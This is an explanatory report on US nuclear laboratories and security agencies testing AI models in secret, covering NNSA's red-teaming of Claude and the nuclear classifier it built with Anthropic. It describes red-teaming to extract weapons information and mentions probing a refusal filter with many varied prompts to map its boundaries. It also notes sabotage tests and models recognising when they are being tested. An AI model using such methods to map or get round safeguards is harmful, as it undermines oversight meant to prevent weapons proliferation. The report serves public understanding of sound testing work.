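# Classified testing of AI models by US nuclear weapons laboratories and security agencies

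## Why nuclear knowledge in AI models has to be tested in secret

In classified testing of AI models, government specialists with secret knowledge examine a commercial model to find out whether it can produce information that would help someone build a weapon or break into protected computers. The earliest publicly known American case concerned nuclear weapons. In April 2024, experts from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, began testing Anthropic's model Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They used red teaming, in which experts try to make a model produce harmful output.

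A large language model such as Claude learns from large amounts of text and then writes replies to people's questions, or prompts. Nobody has a list of the facts it can reproduce, so testers usually find out what it knows by asking it. To test whether its model can describe the inside of a warhead, a company needs someone who can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The company's staff cannot do this because the correct answers are secret and the company is not allowed to have them. Government weapon designers can judge the model's replies, but they are not allowed to show the company the correct answers, and often not the questions either.

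### Restricted Data

The United States protects nuclear secrets under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts that when Congress passed the first version in 1946, it kept the Manhattan Project's strict wartime controls and named the protected information Restricted Data. The current definition in the U.S. Code dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

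This definition applies regardless of who produced the data. Most American secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, a doctrine known as "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’*, a column in the *New York Law Journal*, that the government therefore does not have to show that anybody classified or leaked the information.

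The Energy Department's regulation, Part 1045 in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, is a little less absolute than the statute. Under the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's director of classification has ruled on it. The director must consider factors including whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group, and whether the public would gain from its release. The director can't classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it should be classified. For information that private persons generate without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can decide, in writing, and the department must then announce the decision publicly, though it need not reveal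 any details. If a weapons detail first appears on a company's server, the statute covers it immediately, but under the regulation only those two officials can rule on it, and they may never hear of it.

The boundary between open and secret information also runs within individual subjects. The department presumes that basic physics, general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material, and the generic effects of nuclear explosions are open. It presumes that detailed weapon designs and the details of the critical steps in producing the material are secret. The classification guides that define the boundary more precisely go only to people who need them for their work, so a model's developer can see only roughly where it lies.

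Two other provisions add to the difficulty. An unauthorized leak does not by itself declassify Restricted Data, so the internet text that language models train on may contain information that is still secret. And a person with access to Restricted Data who finds some in the open literature must not confirm its status or technical accuracy, because the confirmation can do more damage than the publication did. That provision covers published material rather than private transcripts, but the same reasoning applies if a company's engineer persuades a model to write a page of weapon physics and asks a government laboratory whether it is right. If the laboratory said yes, the engineer would know that this page, until then one guess among many, was correct.

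### The *Progressive* case

The best-known legal test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland maintained that he had used only unclassified sources. The government conceded that some of the information was public, but claimed the power to censor even public facts once somebody had "synthesized and collated" them into something that would do the country immediate and irreparable harm.

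The district judge, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction that March. To his knowledge, it was the first of its kind against a publication. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the manuscript's design concepts were not in the public literature, while the defendants answered that any diligent seeker could find them. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with Bethe. He added that even where the facts were public, the author had needed skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and guess well. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren feared that the article would give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think it would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry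 and many scientists. He wrote that granting the injunction by mistake would damage press freedom, but refusing it by mistake might lead to nuclear war.

The secret became public anyway. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator about published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered with a secret opinion that the defendants could not read. The government then gave up, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article came out in November 1979. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* also complains that enforcement was uneven, because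 more than twenty-five earlier publications and broadcasts had stated one or more of the three concepts at issue and the government had taken none of them to court.

The case is a weak precedent because only one trial judge accepted the doctrine, and the dispute ended before a higher court could decide whether it was constitutional. Warren's remarks about skill are more relevant today than his injunction. He thought Morland had a rare ability to pick the relevant facts out of a large literature and fit them together. Language models now do that sort of work for anyone who asks.

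### When a model does the assembling

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue that, under the doctrine, a court may well treat a model's reply containing instructions for a nuclear weapon as an illegal communication of Restricted Data, even if the model put the reply together entirely from public sources. The Energy Department's regulation supports their argument, because it allows officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts when the combination amounts to a secret statement.

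They also suggest that the model itself might be secret. If anyone can download a model and extract the information, the model might become secret as soon as training encodes the information in it. If a company keeps the model on its own servers and filters its output, perhaps only the replies would be secret. They doubt that a developer could plead ignorance, because the law punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that it will injure the United States, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models might one day help with nuclear weapons.

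These predictions are made by analogy and rely heavily on the *Progressive* injunction, which was vacated. Zhang and Henderson also question whether restricting information still makes sense if ordinary people can use models capable of reconstructing nuclear secrets, and they suggest paying more attention to controls further downstream. Even so, a developer that takes the argument seriously has a strong reason to leave the testing to the government, because writing its own exam with correct answers would mean compiling Restricted Data, and without those answers the exam would only measure how confident the model sounds.

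### Who may see what

Access to secret information requires both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough for information up to a certain level. The levels for nuclear information are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and they rise with the damage that disclosure would do, from "undue risk" to "exceptionally grave damage". Need to know means that the person's work requires the particular information. A submarine engineer with a clearance, for example, is not entitled to read warhead designs. An AI developer therefore cannot solve its problem simply by getting clearances for a few employees. They would still need a reason to see each secret, and they could not repeat what they learned to the uncleared colleagues who build the model.

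A few government bodies do or organize the testing. NNSA oversees three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, based in Albuquerque, engineers most of the weapons' other parts. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and code-breaking, is interested in models that can hack, which are the subject of Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It deals with the developers on the government's behalf and leads TRAINS, a taskforce of several agencies that test AI for national security risks.

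### Running a model and training it

A language model consists of its weights, many billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. To run it, a computer converts the prompt into numbers, uses the weights to calculate a small piece of text, adds that piece to the prompt, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This process doesn't change the weights, so the weights file is identical before and after testers ask secret questions.

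The questions are stored elsewhere, first in the computer's memory during the calculation. They usually also end up in logs, the records of prompts and replies that operators keep to fix faults and catch misuse.

Training a model, unlike asking it questions, changes its weights. A program compares the model's output with a desired text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more likely next time. A model trained on secret answers may therefore carry them in its weights, where a user with the right prompts might extract them. The same is true of fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a special purpose. A model fine-tuned on Restricted Data has to stay in a classified environment permanently, while one that has only answered secret questions retains none of them once the operator has erased the logs and cleared the memory.

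### What each side protects, and how it escapes

The developer guards its model weights above all, because they come from a very expensive training run and a thief could use them without the company's safeguards. It also keeps its training methods and the workings of its safeguards secret, since rivals would copy the methods and attackers would look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Finally, it protects the conversations of its customers, who expect privacy. The government's experts therefore cannot simply read those conversations to check whether the safeguards work on what real people type.

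The inspector, the party that tests the model, has to protect its questions as well as its answers, because the questions show which topics the specialists consider important. The grading rules show which details separate a dangerous reply from a harmless one. If the threshold, the score at which the government would start to worry, became known, a hostile state would learn how capable a model can become before anyone intervenes, and a developer could tune its model to score just below it.

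Where the test takes place determines whose secrets are most exposed. Testing on the developer's servers sends the inspector's questions through the developer's machines and logs, while testing on the government's servers takes the model's weights out of the developer's control. Even a perfectly secure site can leak secrets, because a test is useful only if some information leaves the site. The inspector's secrets can escape through the prompts, the model's replies, the scores, and the safeguards that the developer builds afterwards.

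A precise prompt reveals part of its own answer. Weapon designers who asked a model about a particular component under particular conditions would reveal that the component and those conditions matter. Vaguer questions are safer to send, but testers learn less from them about what the model knows.

A model's reply about nuclear weapons is dangerous if it is correct, and it may be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen, even if no one in the room recognizes it. The tester's questions can also reveal sensitive information. If the tester drops one line of inquiry and pursues another for an hour, anyone who reads the log can guess which reply was nearly right.

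Test scores can disclose secret information, but the amount has an upper limit. A message with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Take an exam of 100 questions, each marked right or wrong. The full list of marks can carry up to 100 bits, and a developer that has kept the model's replies would learn which of them were correct. The total alone, a number from 0 to 100, carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and a pass or fail result carries at most one. The limit rises with each repeated test, so a developer that could submit a slightly altered model every week and receive a new total each time might gradually work out what the examiners were looking for. Even a single bit can be too much to disclose if it confirms a particular design, which cleared experts are not allowed to do.

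Safeguards can gradually reveal secrets to the public. If a developer uses what it learns from a test to build a filter that refuses dangerous nuclear questions, its engineers learn something about what the government considers dangerous. Outsiders can learn it too, by sending thousands of slightly different questions and noting which ones are refused. A broader filter reveals less than a precise one, but it also turns away physics students and reactor engineers.

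### The mandates

Two presidential documents directed the Energy Department to work on this problem. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register (2023), President Biden told the Secretary of Energy to plan tools and testbeds (facilities equipped for rigorous, repeatable tests) for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's output could amount to a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threat. The department was to do this work solely to guard against such threats. It also had to develop safeguards for models and consult private AI laboratories and outside evaluators.

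The second document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, was much more detailed. In it, Biden put the AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks, but expressly excluded nuclear risk, which he assigned to the Energy Department. NNSA was to seek ways to test models rapidly with Restricted Data and classified threat information, using both automated evaluations and an interface for human red teaming. It also had to prepare the technical and legal arrangements for moving models, including companies' proprietary ones, quickly and securely into its facilities, where the classified information was held.

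The deadlines below follow from the signing dates.

| Due | Task | Document |
|---|---|---|
| July 26, 2024 | Energy Department: plan for evaluation tools and testbeds | 2023 order |
| February 21, 2025 | NNSA: capability for rapid nuclear and radiological testing | 2024 memorandum |
| February 21, 2025 | NSA: capability for rapid classified testing of models' use in cyberattacks | 2024 memorandum |
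| April 22, 2025 | Energy Department: initial nuclear and radiological evaluations, within 30 days of NNSA's receiving a frontier model | 2024 memorandum |
| July 21, 2025 | Energy Department: first yearly assessment for the president | 2024 memorandum |

The April 2025 evaluations had to cover unmodified models and, where appropriate, models that testers had fine-tuned to perform better. The yearly assessment had to summarize each evaluation, judge whether the testing methods were adequate, and recommend any corrective action, including steps to keep Restricted Data from being disclosed in violation of the Atomic Energy Act. Biden's staff had evidently considered that a commercial model might contain such data. Agencies had 30 days to share test results with the AI Safety Institute, within the limits of classification, and the institute would be the main channel for warning developers whose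 models posed a serious danger.

Neither document is in force today. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, about six months after the deadline for the Energy Department's plan, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. On June 5, 2026, he rescinded the 2024 memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI in military and intelligence work. Its public text does not assign NNSA to test models for nuclear risk. The closest provision directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises.

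The testing may still be going on, even though the explicit mandate for it is gone. Trump's memorandum leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Atomic Energy Act, which is the source of the secrecy, is unchanged. On its undated web page *AI*, the Department of Energy says it leads the government's nuclear and radiological evaluations of frontier models through NNSA. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by September 3, 2026, which could contain a new order to test models for nuclear knowledge.

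## NNSA's tests of Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of its nuclear work with NNSA. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, dates a "formal partnership" with the agency to February 2024. In an August 2025 article, however, Anthropic wrote that the two had partnered "last April". It must have meant April 2024, because the article describes a year of testing, and Axios also reported that testing began that month. The two sides probably reached an agreement in February and started work two months later. Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model that Anthropic named as a subject of the tests, went on sale in March 2024, which fits this order. The text of the agreement is not public.

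### Bringing the model to the questions

Anthropic supplied NNSA with a copy of Claude 3 Sonnet for use on a classified network. If NNSA's specialists had used Claude over the internet, as other customers do, their questions would have passed through Anthropic's computers. Anthropic prepared the model through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and the copy ran in an Amazon cloud that the Energy Department uses for Top Secret work. That cloud resembles the commercial service, in which customers rent time on Amazon's servers, but it is not connected to the public internet and its users need clearances. Anthropic told Axios it believed that no frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, had run in a Top Secret environment before.

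NNSA staff then red-teamed Claude. The published accounts do not describe a session, but the set-up implies the main steps. A specialist types a question, compares Claude's reply with what they know about real weapons, and decides what to ask next, perhaps rephrasing a question that Claude refused or asking more about a point that it got nearly right. The questions, replies and notes stay on the classified network, and NNSA decides afterwards what it can tell Anthropic.

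The work began as a pilot. When Axios revealed it in November 2024, NNSA was due to continue it through February 2025 and could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June. President Biden's memorandum also set February 2025 as the deadline for NNSA to be able to test models rapidly. Wendin Smith, who commented for the agency, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, so NNSA was presumably thinking mostly about terrorists and states that do not yet have nuclear weapons.

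Anthropic had already released Claude 3 Sonnet when the testing began, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been out for months when Axios described the pilot. Anthropic could learn from the tests about a risk it was already taking, but it was too late to hold back either release.

The tests continued after the pilot. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations, and in the Opus 4.5 system card, published that November, it described the partnership as continuing. The card refers only to evaluations of "our AI models", so it is unclear whether NNSA tested Opus 4.5 and, if so, whether it did so before the release.

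### Who could see what

Anthropic and NNSA have published only an outline of the arrangement, and several details that matter for security are missing from it.

| | Documented or directly implied | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anthropic supplied a copy, which ran in the Top Secret cloud | Whether encryption or contract terms kept NNSA and Amazon staff from copying or altering it |
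| Prompts | NNSA staff wrote them and entered them on the classified network | Whether any cleared employees of Anthropic or Amazon could read them |
| Replies | NNSA staff read and judged them | How long NNSA keeps the logs, and who may search them |
| Findings | NNSA gives Anthropic high-level metrics and guidance | What the metrics measure, and how detailed the guidance is |

Testers can question a model without seeing its weights, just as customers of commercial cloud services send prompts and receive replies without ever getting the weights file. If the Top Secret cloud offered Claude in the same way, NNSA's specialists had no more access to the weights than an ordinary customer, although whoever ran the servers would still have controlled the machines that held the weights. Protecting the weights therefore depended on Amazon's security and the government's good faith.

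It is also unclear which version of the model the specialists questioned. Anthropic runs many of its own tests for weapons risks on "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. A refusal hides information the model could provide, and a user may later find a way around it. If NNSA had only the public version, its specialists could have measured how well Claude's safeguards worked against them, but they would have learned less about what information the model could provide. A helpful-only version would have shown them more of that information but less about the safeguards.

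### What NNSA tells Anthropic

The Opus 4.5 system card covers nuclear and radiological risks in one paragraph. In it, Anthropic says it runs no internal tests in this area and does not publish the results of NNSA's tests. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance", which Anthropic uses to develop safety measures with the agency.

Anthropic does not define "high-level metrics". If NNSA rated each model on a five-level risk scale, each rating could carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. The guidance is harder to limit because a paragraph of advice can carry far more. Protecting NNSA's secrets therefore depends more on how carefully its classification officials review the guidance than on how little information the ratings carry.

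Anthropic uses these brief messages to help decide how strongly it must protect a model. It released Opus 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's red team writes a report on the model's abilities, a second team criticizes the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide which safeguards are necessary. These two officials can ask to see how the model handled each biology task, but for nuclear weapons they have to rely on what NNSA tells them.

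Anthropic's public description of its weapons tests narrowed in 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has chapters on four kinds of catastrophic risk. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, and the others are about automated research and sabotage by AI models. None is about nuclear weapons, though the company adds that it also considers other risks important. In 2025 Anthropic called its thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but by autumn 2026 they were CB-1 and CB-2. On its Transparency Hub, a website about its models, Anthropic (2026) summarizes chemical and biological tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 but does not mention nuclear ones. These short summaries leave out many tests, so the omission does not show that NNSA has stopped. But readers can no longer infer from a threshold's name that anyone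 has checked a model for nuclear knowledge.

### The price of secrecy

Under this arrangement, the questions never leave the inspector's network, so Anthropic's engineers cannot leak them, hackers who break into the company cannot steal them, and nobody can accidentally train the next model on them. Keeping the questions out of training also makes the test more reliable, because a model trained on them may pass without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

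This protection makes it harder for Anthropic to fix a model that does badly in a test. Suppose NNSA reports that a new model is more dangerous than the previous one. In ordinary red teaming, the testers would hand over the worst conversations. The company's engineers would replay them with varied wording to find out whether the model had memorized a fact or worked it out. They would then retrain the model and replay the conversations to check whether the problem was gone. Anthropic can't do this with conversations it isn't allowed to read. It can remove nuclear material from the training data or make Claude refuse more nuclear questions, but both measures are imprecise, and it then has to wait for NNSA to test again. NNSA eventually wrote a list of warning signs at a lower level of secrecy to give the company something more precise to work with, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.

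Secrecy also makes it hard for Anthropic to judge how much a given ability matters. In the Opus 4.5 card, the company says that "information access restrictions" partly explain its limited understanding of who might use AI in an advanced state biological weapons program and which abilities would help them. Anthropic runs many of its own tests in that area but has none for nuclear weapons.

Outsiders learn even less about the nuclear tests. The same card includes a statement by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, on whether an early version of Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. According to the statement, the institute tested the model for eight days, found no sabotage, and doubted part of its own result because models can sometimes recognize a test. The card gives no dates, findings or reservations for the nuclear tests of the model in question, so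 readers cannot tell whether those tests were careful or superficial. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could do their own testing. Cleared experts may therefore have been able to check some of the work, but the public has no way of knowing.

### Can a model know secrets that nobody taught it?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that this kind of work proves much. She has a background in nuclear safety, and the institute is a research organization critical of the AI industry. In the *WIRED* article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether Anthropic could keep Claude from helping to build a nuclear weapon. Khlaaf calls the company's promise both a magic trick and "security theater", a view the AI Now Institute also published. She argues that a language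 model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Khlaaf made this remark about the classifier, but it applies equally to the tests. If specialists question a model for a year and get nothing dangerous, the model may lack dangerous information. That is reassuring about this model, but it doesn't show whether the same questions would draw dangerous information out of a model that had it.

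Nobody can say how reassuring a clean result should be without knowing how sensitive the test is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that before any testing there is a 5 percent chance that a model can produce a certain secret. If the specialists' questions would bring out such knowledge nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. If they would succeed only one time in five, it lowers the chance only to about 4 percent.

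NNSA could measure the sensitivity of its tests by training a copy of the model on real secrets, inside its classified environment, and checking whether the test questions got the copy to reveal them. It is not publicly known whether NNSA ever did this.

The usual reply to Khlaaf is that a model can reveal secrets that nobody deliberately taught it. Its training data may already include some in leaked documents, and it may work out others from public facts, as people have. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and prohibited its distribution. Howard Morland did something similar for the hydrogen bomb three years later.

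But Phillips's case also supports Khlaaf's objection. If a physics student could produce a design with the library of 1976, a model that produces one today may add little to the danger, and obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium remains the harder part. Anthropic accepts the principle behind this objection and measures a model's contribution to weapons risks against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. An answer that anyone could have found with a search engine should therefore count for little. A model would contribute more by helping with the steps where an amateur gets stuck, such as noticing that a plausible design will not work.

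Khlaaf's objection is stronger against the early tests than against later ones. Claude 3 Sonnet was poor at long chains of technical reasoning, so it could probably reproduce only the weapons information in its training data. Models in 2026 reason much better, so the same assumption is less safe for them. But the reply to Khlaaf shows only that a model could assemble nuclear secrets. NNSA may know whether Claude has ever done so, but it has not told the public. Even a test that found no secrets would be a useful baseline, provided that NNSA asked each new model the same questions and could see when the answers began to change.

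### The dispute of 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Trump administration over a separate matter, the military use of Claude. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the later court opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on February 24 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26. The *Washington Post* reported that the argument had come to a head over whether, in a hypothetical nuclear attack, the military could use Claude to shoot down an intercontinental missile headed for the United States.

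On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, PBS reported. The same day, Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk," a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries that might sabotage American equipment. He argued in his letter to Congress that the company's restrictions on how its products could be used were a danger to national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. He made the designation formal on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

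Anthropic has so far failed in court to get the Pentagon's label removed. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling would give the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors and that it conflicted with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

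### What happened to the nuclear tests

NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so Hegseth's label did not directly bind it, but Trump's order to all agencies did. Asked about the nuclear work the following week, an NNSA spokesperson said that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", Salem (2026) reported on March 6 in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The review presumably covered the tests of Claude in a Top Secret cloud, but its outcome is not public. The Energy Department's statement that it leads the nuclear evaluation of frontier models is undated, so it does not show whether NNSA still tests Claude.

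The tests were a small part of what the review had to cover. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted that Claude was available throughout the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that other federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using it without endangering their government work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the Pentagon's formal notice applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts.

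The reasons for the ban had little to do with the purpose of the tests. The ban was meant to stop agencies from depending on a company whose terms the administration rejects. NNSA was testing Claude because of what members of the public might do with it, and they could still use it after the ban. If NNSA has stopped testing, the government is no longer tracking a risk that remains.

### NSA keeps Claude, then loses part of it

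The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's designation did cover it, but it used Anthropic's technology anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported in April that NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, which the company had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. By June the agency was bringing about six Anthropic engineers into its offices to help it use Mythos, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), which summarizes a report in that newspaper that was also based on anonymous sources. It is unclear whether NSA used the model to attack foreign networks or only to look for weaknesses in American ones.

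There is better evidence for the defensive work. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on June 11 that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of NSA. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that an unnamed official later confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner's account is secondhand and does not specify how many systems NSA tested or how much access the model had at the start.

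NSA then lost some of this access, apparently for a different reason. On June 12 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and a more limited version called Fable 5. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by switching both off for all customers. On June 23, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5. GovConWire linked the loss to the June 12 order rather than to the older designation. If NSA lost access because Anthropic switched the model off, the agency had been relying on a service the company controlled. A copy on an isolated government network, like the one NNSA tested, would probably have kept running.

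Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick soon allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, after Anthropic worked with the government on the risks and promised to develop standards for future releases. His department did not disclose how many organizations it had approved or how it chose them, so it is unclear whether the affected parts of NSA regained access. In early September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

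## The nuclear classifier NNSA and Anthropic built together

Anthropic could learn roughly how dangerous Claude was from an NNSA rating, but its engineers could not build a safeguard from one. They instead used the agency's shareable list of warning signs to build a classifier, which Anthropic announced on August 21, 2025, six months before the dispute with the Trump administration. The classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations on nuclear subjects into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email.

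NNSA's tests in the Top Secret cloud examined what Claude could tell someone about nuclear weapons, while the classifier is meant to detect users seeking that information. The classifier could be useful even if Heidy Khlaaf is right that Claude holds no nuclear secrets, since a person who keeps asking a chatbot for help with a bomb is still worth noticing.

### From a secret test to a shareable list

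By spring 2025 NNSA's staff had spent a year red teaming Claude. They used that work to write the risk indicators, a list of topics and technical details that are signs a conversation may be about weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic does not state the list's classification level. The list presumably contains no Restricted Data, because Anthropic planned to offer its method to the whole AI industry, where few engineers have clearances.

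The list is possible because recognizing a worrying question takes less knowledge than answering it. A pharmacist's assistant can learn which combinations of purchases to report without learning how to make the drug. Similarly, an engineer can train a classifier to flag certain subjects when they come up together without knowing how a weapon designer would deal with them.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams built the classifier to work in real time. The company has not said whether they gave the indicators to a language model as written instructions or trained a model on labeled examples. To test the classifier, they used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. They ran these prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA's specialists checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier,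 and the two sides repeated the cycle.

| Step | What crossed to the other side | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA writes the indicators and example prompts | Both, to Anthropic | Classified questions and correct answers |
| Anthropic generates prompts and runs the classifier | Test results, to NNSA | Users' conversations |
| NNSA checks the labels | Feedback, to Anthropic | Presumably, any classified reasons for a label |

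### Why the prompts were synthetic

Anyone who tests a classifier needs conversations whose correct labels are already known. Anthropic had plenty of real conversations, but it had to protect its users' data and could not simply send them to a nuclear weapons agency to label. NNSA had a year's worth of red-teaming questions, but those were on a classified network. Anthropic generated synthetic prompts from examples that NNSA had already decided it could share. These prompts did not come from users, and they included plenty of concerning questions, which are rare in ordinary use. A company spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for generating the prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

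NNSA reveals less by checking whether a prompt is labeled correctly than by checking whether an answer is technically correct. If a specialist marks a prompt as concerning, Anthropic learns that the subject worries NNSA but not whether any technical statement in the prompt is true. The specialists could therefore help without breaking the rule against confirming nuclear secrets.

Labels can still leak information. If two prompts differ in a single detail and NNSA marks only one of them as concerning, that detail evidently matters. A round of 300 labels can also carry far more information than an overall score. NNSA could reduce the leak by declining to label prompts that come too close to a secret, but those are the prompts whose labels would improve the classifier most.

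NNSA could not put its most sensitive questions among the examples, so the synthetic prompts test only how well the classifier handles the dangers on the shareable list. More prompts of the same kind would not fix this. The classifier may miss a question that only a weapon designer would recognize as dangerous. NNSA could measure this gap by copying the classifier onto its own classified network, running its secret questions through it, and telling Anthropic only the percentage it caught. It is not publicly known whether NNSA has done this. Sealed hardware, which is meant to hide data even from the machine's owner, might one day let NNSA and Anthropic compare secret questions with private conversations directly.

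### The test results

In what Anthropic called preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, mislabeled the other 5.2 percent as benign, and raised no false alarms on benign prompts. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the missed prompts as benign conversations labeled harmful, but later corrected the error.

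Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but its three percentages are enough to work out the proportions. The classifier's only errors were missed concerning prompts. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 5.2 percent of *p* must equal the overall error rate of 3.8 percent:

*p* × 0.052 = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore concerning. FedScoop reported a total of more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones. These are estimates calculated from the published percentages, assuming those percentages refer to the full set. The smallest total above 300 that fits all three percentages in whole prompts is 312, with 12 missed.

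Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb is that its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 81 prompts, that limit is about 3.7 percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of benign nuclear conversations would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 81. The detection rate, measured on 219 prompts, is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence range of roughly 91 to 97 percent.

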